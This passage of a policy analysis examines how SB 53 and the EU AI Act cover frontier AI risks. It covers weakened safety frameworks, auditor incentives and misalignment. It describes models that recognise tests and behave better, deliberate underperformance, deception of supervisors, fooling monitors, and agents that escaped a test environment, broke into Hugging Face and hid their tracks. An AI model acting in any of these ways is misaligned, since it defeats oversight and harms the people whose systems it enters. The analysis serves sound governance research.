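A company can also make its duties easier by rewriting its framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold for AI research partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It removed that figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

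For 64% of material changes, including new commitments, the company's explanation omitted what had changed or in which direction. For 30%, it omitted even the general type of change. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments, failing to fully explain 70% of those changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened commitments.

SB 53 requires a large developer to justify a material change, but the justification can leave out most of the details. Companies did not fully explain 60% of the changes in revisions made before the law took effect and 67% of those made afterwards. With only three revisions before and five after, this difference could easily be chance. These figures exclude xAI because Zhu found no public explanation for any of its revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes.

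Zhu's counts give minor and major promises equal weight. Claude models did much of the coding, and no second person independently checked it. When other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, but they also found that most changes weakened the promises.

### What if the model recognises the test?

Even a developer that pays for a thorough test can get a misleading result if the model realises that it is being tested and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Later models may well do better.

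Recognising a test sometimes changes how a model behaves, which makes the test less reliable. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

Suppose a model would try to evade oversight in 5% of real tasks. If it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, testers will measure a rate of only 1%. A developer could publish that figure in good faith, and both it and its readers would underestimate how often the model evades oversight in real use.

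Models recognising that they are being tested is mainly a problem for tests of misalignment, which measure what a model tends to do. A model that recognises a virology exam will usually still answer the questions, unless it deliberately does badly. Signatories to the EU's code are supposed to guard against deliberate underperformance, but SB 53 does not specifically mention it. To make its results more informative, a developer could report how often its model appeared to notice a test and whether it behaved better when it did.

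### Anthropic's two frameworks

In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and keep its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. It also said SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition intensified.

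Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy. According to GovAI's paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised since the first version in 2023 to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In the version in force until February 2026, Anthropic said it would pause training if a model reached certain capabilities before the company had the required security.

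Under the new version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic published a long post about its decision to abandon the pause. But Zhu counted 86 material changes in the revision, and the post did not mention 27 of them even in general terms. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

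Having two documents probably reduces Anthropic's legal risk. If the company broke the voluntary policy, the state might have to rely on SB 53's rule against misleading statements.

Anthropic has also changed the compliance framework three times. In March 2026, six days after the voluntary policy changed, Anthropic revised the framework's risk tiers in all four of the EU's compulsory categories and summarized the changes in two sentences. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its hosting site, so readers couldn't check whether the new tiers were stricter or looser. This is more worrying than it would be for a voluntary policy because the framework has legal force.

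#### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

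Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, Anthropic could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which calls that level of security "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition".

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were unconvinced. One said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own promises to pause. Stuart Russell, another reviewer, complained on the institute's website that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely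 think it broke its word.

Anthropic has a point that a promise it can't keep is worth little, and it has added a useful one in return. It now promises to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, though its models did not yet require that review in February. The critics have the better argument about the pause, because a promise to stop matters most when a competitor is close behind, which is when the new version lets Anthropic continue.

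### Does a legal minimum lower voluntary ambition?

A company that used to set its own standard may settle for the legal one once it exists. Zhu's clearest example is Microsoft, which had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the interval in the EU's code, "to align with regulatory obligations", as it put it.

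xAI may have done something similar. It had promised not to deploy a model that was dishonest in half or more of the cases in a particular test. In June 2026 it replaced that figure with general criteria for accepting systemic risk, which closely resemble the wording of the EU's code. xAI gave no reason, so the influence of the code is a guess.

But companies were weakening their promises well before the law applied. In revisions before SB 53 took effect, they weakened or removed 78% of the existing commitments they materially changed, compared with 72% afterwards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a promise to pause with one to "act promptly", and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's own account. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised doubts about another early promise when Claude Opus 4 came out in 2025.

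Competition therefore looks like a more important cause than regulation. Anthropic blamed a lack of effective rules and has since called for a law requiring all frontier developers to test their models and publish summaries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

The law has also led companies to write more down, but a longer framework can still be weaker. In April 2026, Meta added 57 commitments to its framework and weakened or removed 11. One of the 11 was a rule against releasing a model in its "high" risk category. Meta may now release such a model if the safeguards are strong enough.

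Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. SB 53 doesn't require developers to pause, so it can't replace a promise to do so.

### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

An outside auditor could find out that the minimal biology test lasted only a day, but the developer would normally choose and pay the auditor. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers already see this problem with outside testers, who are less independent when a developer such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind pays them.

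Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If the auditor is sure that a bad report would end the contract, giving one means losing $10 million. With a 10% chance that anyone would discover a dishonest report, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh that loss.

Financial auditing has dealt with this conflict for much longer. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay for their own audits, but the act gave independent board members the job of hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling many consulting services to the same client, and created a public body to inspect auditing firms.

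*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, which suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made several changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered.

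A regulator could choose the auditors of frontier AI, pay them from a fee on developers, and repeat some of the tests. Repeating the tests would be harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, because there are few agreed methods for testing AI.

Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, the company appoints its own reviewers. The policy says they must have no major conflicts of interest, will see material with little or no redaction, and will publish their criticism. That is more than SB 53 requires, but reviewers who hope to be appointed again still have a reason to soften their criticism.

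### What makes paper compliance risky?

False-statement rules are the simplest protection. Anthropic has proposed that federal law explicitly forbid developers from lying about compliance with their frameworks, as SB 53 already does. A company that claimed 20 days of outside testing when there had been only one would take a serious risk. The rule does much less against the minimal summary, which contains no false claim. It could even encourage companies to be vague, since leaving out figures removes the risk of misstating them.

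Internal records could change that. If a company's managers wrote that the biology test was useless and it then told the public the risk was acceptable, the company's statement might be misleading. The state would probably need an employee to reveal those records.

Whistleblowers are well placed to expose a weak test because they know which version was tested and how much time the testers had. But the institute's reviewers found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy, and that even the best policies included little about how the company would investigate a complaint. The reviewers also faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company. An employee may also have no breach to report if the company promised only "appropriate methods" in its framework.

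A regulator can detect poor testing without a leak by running its own tests, which the EU's AI Office has the power to do. It could use questions the developer has never seen, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. Vanschoren notes that AI Luminate, a set of safety tests, already mixes public and private prompts for this reason. If the regulator then found much more dangerous capability than the developer had reported, that would be strong evidence that the developer's test was poor. But the regulator would need the same resources as any other thorough tester.

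Rivals, journalists and researchers can check whatever is public. The Midas Project based its allegations against OpenAI on the company's own documents, and SaferAI and Zhu needed published frameworks to make their comparisons. Outsiders can easily spot a missing risk tier or a deleted promise, but they can't see a test result the company left out. They know even less about models that only the company's staff use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what developers should reveal about those models.

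Some improvements would take little work. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change made the commitment stronger or weaker. A rule could also require a few facts about each test: the version tested, the safeguards switched off, the number of attempts, the threshold set in advance, and the time and access that outsiders had. The developer in the example could write those facts down in an afternoon. It would then have to admit that its biology test consisted of 50 questions to an unfinished model, or pay for a better test.

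## Which risks has the law priced, and is misalignment among them?

Weapons misuse and hacking come closest to being priced, because the law names both and outsiders can test for both. Misalignment is only partly priced. European and Californian law both cover models that escape their developers' control, but no developer is known to have paid a fine for such a loss of control, and a model may hide the problem from its testers. The law has barely priced AI that automates AI research or the harm that many AI systems could do by interacting.

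### Seven risks and four questions

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "EU" means the AI Act and its code of practice.

| Risk | Is it named? | Is there a duty to assess it? | Can an outsider check the work? | Does a material loss follow from neglect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Yes, in the EU and SB 53 | Yes; the EU sets standards for tests, while SB 53 enforces the developer's own framework | Yes; the EU requires outside evaluators, with exceptions | Possibly; the EU can fine 3% of turnover but has not done so |
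| Cyber misuse | Yes in the EU; SB 53 covers only attacks without human oversight | Yes, as for CBRN | Yes; government institutes also run hacking tests | Yes, once; Anthropic lost 18 days' sales of two models |
| Harmful manipulation | Only in the EU | Only in the EU | Partly; the EU requires outside evaluators, but SB 53 doesn't cover the risk | Possibly, through an EU fine |
| Loss of control through misalignment | Yes, in the EU and SB 53 | Yes, but developers set the thresholds | Partly; a model may behave differently in a test | Partly; lawsuits and a lost release, but no known fine |
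| Internal use | Yes in SB 53; lawyers dispute how far the EU Act applies | Yes in SB 53 | Hardly; California gets confidential summaries | Hardly; SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation |
| AI that automates AI research | Only as a source of other risks, in the EU | Only as part of loss of control | Hardly; the AI Office gets the developer's description | No; it has no penalty of its own, and faster research is profitable |
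| Many interacting systems | Only as a source of other risks, in the EU | Only as part of other risks | Hardly; evaluators assess one developer's model | No; victims would struggle to show whose model was at fault |

Even the top two rows are weaker evidence than they seem that the law has priced those risks. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is the only large loss in the table that a government imposed over misuse, and careful testing might not have prevented it. The American chatbot lawsuits add little to the price the law puts on manipulation, because they mostly concern harm to individual users.

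As an example of the last row, suppose four developers' purchasing agents each react sensibly to the others' orders, and together they empty a country's stock of a medicine. An evaluator who tested each model alone might find nothing wrong. If the expected harm is $40 million and any one developer could prevent it for $15 million, one of them should. But a developer that expects to bear a quarter of the harm would spend $15 million to save $10 million, so each does better to leave prevention to the others.

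The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists collusion, conflict and other interactions between AI systems as things to consider when identifying risks. It suggests safeguards, such as identifying agents and giving them special communication protocols, but doesn't include these interactions among the four risks that companies must always assess. SB 53 counts only harm from a "single incident involving a frontier model", which fits a swarm of one company's agents much better than a gradual failure involving several companies.

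### The case that misalignment already has a price

The legal texts address misalignment explicitly. The EU's code requires every signatory to assess loss of control, and it lists misalignment first among the possible origins. Signatories should also consider model tendencies such as "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that would bind a person in the same position.

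A signatory may also have to reassess its whole safety framework after a near miss involving its own model or a similar one. OpenAI's trouble with escaping agents could therefore require Google to reassess its framework. The European Commission mentioned both loss of control and "AI acting outside human control" in its notice about the start of enforcement, which 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reproduces.

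California's law addresses misalignment almost as directly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists a model evading its developer's or user's control as one of three routes to catastrophic risk. If a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, the developer may have to report it even if nobody has been hurt. Anthropic's compliance framework also covers sabotage by AI, so the company could violate SB 53 by breaking a commitment it made on that subject.

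Some kinds of misalignment also cost developers revenue. Customers will leave a coding agent that deletes their files or fakes its test results, so developers would work on this sort of misalignment without any law.

### The case that it does not

Naming a risk has little effect without agreement on how much of it is too much. The EU's code requires measurable tiers for loss of control, but developers can define them solely by what a model is able to do, and limits on what it tends to do are optional. For example, a developer could set its top tier at "able to copy itself to another company's servers and run there for a month" without limiting how often the model lies to its supervisors.

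Setting such a limit would be easier than showing that a model meets it. If testers see no bad behaviour in *n* independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model deceives its supervisors in fewer than one task in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean runs. At $1,000 for each run of 100 million tokens, that costs $30 million, or nearly half of the high-case budget for all testing and security. Short runs would cost far less but show little about long, unsupervised work. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a model doing a million tasks a day could deceive its supervisors 100 times a day.

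The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, the testers need five times as many runs, at a cost of $150 million. They also need to know the 80% figure, and they probably don't. If the model recognises every test, more runs won't help.

The possible harm is also far larger than any fine, damages award or insurance payment. In the worst case, where people permanently lose control of powerful AI systems, there might be no working court to enforce payment.

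Finally, neither the EU's code nor SB 53 requires research into the causes of misalignment. Suppose a model lies about its work in 2% of long tasks. The developer could spend $20 million on a monitor that catches nine lies in ten, or $200 million on finding out why the model lies and how to train it not to. The monitor is the obvious choice this year, and the law allows it. But the next model may be better at fooling monitors, and a developer that chose the monitor will still know little about why its models lie. The research is also harder to justify to shareholders because competitors could copy it for free once it is published.

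The introductory part of the code says that its rules should encourage developers to advance the science of safety, and in principle the rules could create demand for this research indirectly. If no monitor were good enough, a signatory could not go ahead until it found a better solution. But the developer decides whether the monitor is good enough, and the AI Office would need strong evidence to overrule it.

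The law therefore gives developers some reason to look for misalignment and much less reason to cure it.

### What did the 2026 incidents cost?

Three sets of incidents in 2026 show the harm that losing control of a model has caused. The first was the attack on Hugging Face. In July, while OpenAI was testing two models' hacking ability, about 700 of its agents escaped the test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to cover their tracks, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. This fits the definition of misalignment well, because the agents were trying to complete their test by means that OpenAI had not intended.

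OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Bot Mutiny's list of the company's incidents. The third set of incidents involved Anthropic, whose models entered three organisations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx reports that a configuration error had left the supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. A developer that can't keep a model inside a test has a control problem, even though careless test design may explain these cases better than the models' aims do.

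In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen listed incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico.

#### Fines and claims

No fine over any of these incidents had become public by early December. The EU did question both companies, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from both, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny. Answering takes lawyers' and engineers' time, which is a small expense for either company.

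The Hugging Face attack also led to two lawsuits. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California sued seven weeks later. Its suit could become expensive because it asks for penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

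LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing someone else's computers, or causing such access, without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group also cites the state's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy. The ban makes it harder for OpenAI to say that its agents acted alone. But it doesn't obviously prove that OpenAI *knowingly* caused the access, and the company learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. The group may do better by stressing what OpenAI did know. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, the suit alleges that the company switched off its cyber safeguards and then supervised the agents poorly.

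LASST also has to show that the attack harmed it. It says it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in and reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, is not a party to the suit. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". LASST mainly wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and make the company change its practices. Such an order could cost OpenAI more than modest damages would.

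No claim over the Medicare or Anthropic incidents seems to have become public. The victim of an intrusion like these pays most of the bill, because it has to find out what happened and secure its systems again.

#### Pauses and lost releases

The larger costs probably came from the developers' own decisions. The Pulse of NH reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, slowed the company's development in September, and that the company then halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Misalignment caused the halt. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

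OpenAI has not said how much it lost, but losses at other companies can be roughly estimated. If a developer with Anthropic's computing bill left a tenth of its computers idle for two weeks, it would waste about $69 million. If a company with $65 billion in revenue delayed a model that would have added 5% to sales, it would lose about $28 million a week after computing costs, or $366 million over three months. Both the idle-computer loss and the three-month loss exceed the high-case budget for testing and security, and the three-month loss is 366 times SB 53's maximum fine.

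This is the best evidence that misalignment has a financial cost. A developer that expects such losses has good reason to spend an extra $25 million on secure test environments. But no law is known to have forced OpenAI to hold the model back. Another company with the same test results, or OpenAI under more pressure, could have decided differently.

Developers also face legal consequences mainly for incidents that somebody notices. Anthropic found its three intrusions only because it went back through its old test runs, and officials sent it questions after it disclosed them. A company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. The EU's scientific advisers are worried that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. Developers have a financial reason not to look very hard unless the penalties for failing to look are at least as severe as the consequences of disclosure.

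### Does the EU Act reach models still under test?

The Commission may not be able to fine anyone for these incidents, because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the incidents the first test of the rules' limits.

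Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that, because of the exemption, the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He said its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from a test, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service.

An anonymous Commission official partly agreed, saying that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

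Scannell's argument is stronger on the wording. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the test environment. The Commission's argument is stronger on purpose, since a rule against large-scale harm would be odd if it did not cover an actual attack that affected customers in the EU just because the model behind it was not yet for sale. The Commission's case would also be stronger if the model was already on the market, because the exemption covers only what happens before then.

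The code doesn't resolve the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, which commits them to managing risks during development as well as after release. But if the Act doesn't cover testing, the Commission may have no power to fine a company that breaks the part of this commitment about development.

Even if the Commission wins, its reading would allow fines only for escapes that affect the EU. A developer whose agents broke into an Australian health portal would probably be safe from an EU fine, and so would one that secured its test environment badly but was lucky. A fine would then depend on harm, like a damages claim. The Commission does seem interested in prevention. In its first requests, it asked whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

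#### Models that stay inside the company

A related dispute concerns models that a company uses but doesn't sell. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A developer could also keep a model to itself permanently. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers such models.

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes a company's own use of the system within the EU. It can also apply where people in the EU use a system's output, so it might cover an AI agent that writes software in California for European customers.

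Recital 97 of the EU AI Act says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer that uses an unreleased model only to design its successor could call this scientific research. The Commission could reply that the successor is a commercial product and that the research is essential to it. If the developer won, one of the uses that most worry researchers would be largely exempt from the Act.

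### Proposals to cover AI that does AI research

In AI-driven research, a model might help build a more capable one, which then does the same, until people can no longer understand or check the results. A misaligned model could also pass its faults on to its successors. Developers have set thresholds for this risk in their frameworks. Anthropic's framework, for example, sets one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Pistillo quotes, the company said that models with highly effective supporting software might not be far from that point.

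Existing law covers a little of this. When an EU signatory assesses loss of control, it must consider the model's ability to create or improve other models. Its model report must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to use AI in further development over the next six months. SB 53's summaries on internal use could also mention automated research, but only if the developer has assessed it as a catastrophic risk.

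American proposals would go further. The reworked FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. President Biden's earlier memorandum on AI and national security told the Commerce Department to concentrate on testing several abilities, including whether models could automate the development of other models. In Europe, the AI Office briefed the AI Act's advisory forum on the automation of AI research in November, Uuk reports, but the briefing took stock of the subject and did not propose new duties.

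Any new duty would need a workable definition of what triggers it. Developers already use AI to write much of their code, so a rule triggered by any AI assistance would cover almost everything they do. If the rule applied only when no person was involved, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step without reading it. Disclosure could start with figures that are harder to fake, such as how much computing power AI agents use for research and how many of the agents' changes a person has actually examined. An auditor could check both figures against the company's logs.

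The rule would also have to overcome the competitive pressure that Anthropic described to its investors. A published figure won't outweigh that pressure, but it would at least let regulators see when automated research was speeding up.

### Does misuse testing displace alignment work?

Making developers pay for tests of weapons and hacking capabilities could leave fewer people to work on misalignment. Suppose a company has 30 people who can run demanding tests of AI models, ten of whom study misalignment, and a new law creates work for six more. If the company hires six people, the alignment team stays the same size. If it can't hire them in time, it may move six people from the alignment team, leaving four. This could happen because people with these skills are scarce and companies are likely to put work with a legal deadline first.

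But much of what a company builds for misuse testing is also useful for studying misalignment. Both need engineers who can get a model to show its full abilities, secure environments for running it, and people who can read long records of what it did. Testers can use a simulated corporate network to see whether a model is able to break into a company when told to and, with different instructions, whether it breaks in when told *not* to. The overlap is smaller in biology, where a trial of 153 novices in a laboratory produces almost nothing that an alignment researcher could use.

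The Hugging Face attack is an example of both effects. It took place during a test of hacking ability, and researchers learned a good deal from the agents' behaviour about how models cooperate and hide what they are doing. But the test also created the danger, because measuring a model's full hacking ability means switching off safeguards, as is expected under the EU's code. If such rules lead to more hacking tests, developers will need to spend more on containment, or mandatory misuse testing could itself cause losses of control.

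The evidence on displacement is very thin. Nobody seems to have published figures for a developer's alignment staff or budget before and after a testing law took effect. The few hints in companies' frameworks are mixed. xAI dropped a numerical limit on dishonesty when it adopted language close to the EU code's. This might be displacement, but xAI gave no reason for the change. Anthropic included sabotage and loss of control in the framework it wrote for SB 53, so the law made some of its alignment promises enforceable. Neither case shows how much research the company did.

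Required testing seems most likely to displace alignment research at small developers that can't hire quickly, and least likely to at the largest ones, which could pay for both out of a small share of revenue. This is a guess based on costs. Signatories of the EU's code have to describe the resources they give their evaluation teams, but neither the code nor SB 53 requires companies to report what they spend on alignment research. Adding that figure to the model report would cost almost nothing, and after two or three years it would show whether money had moved from alignment research to testing.
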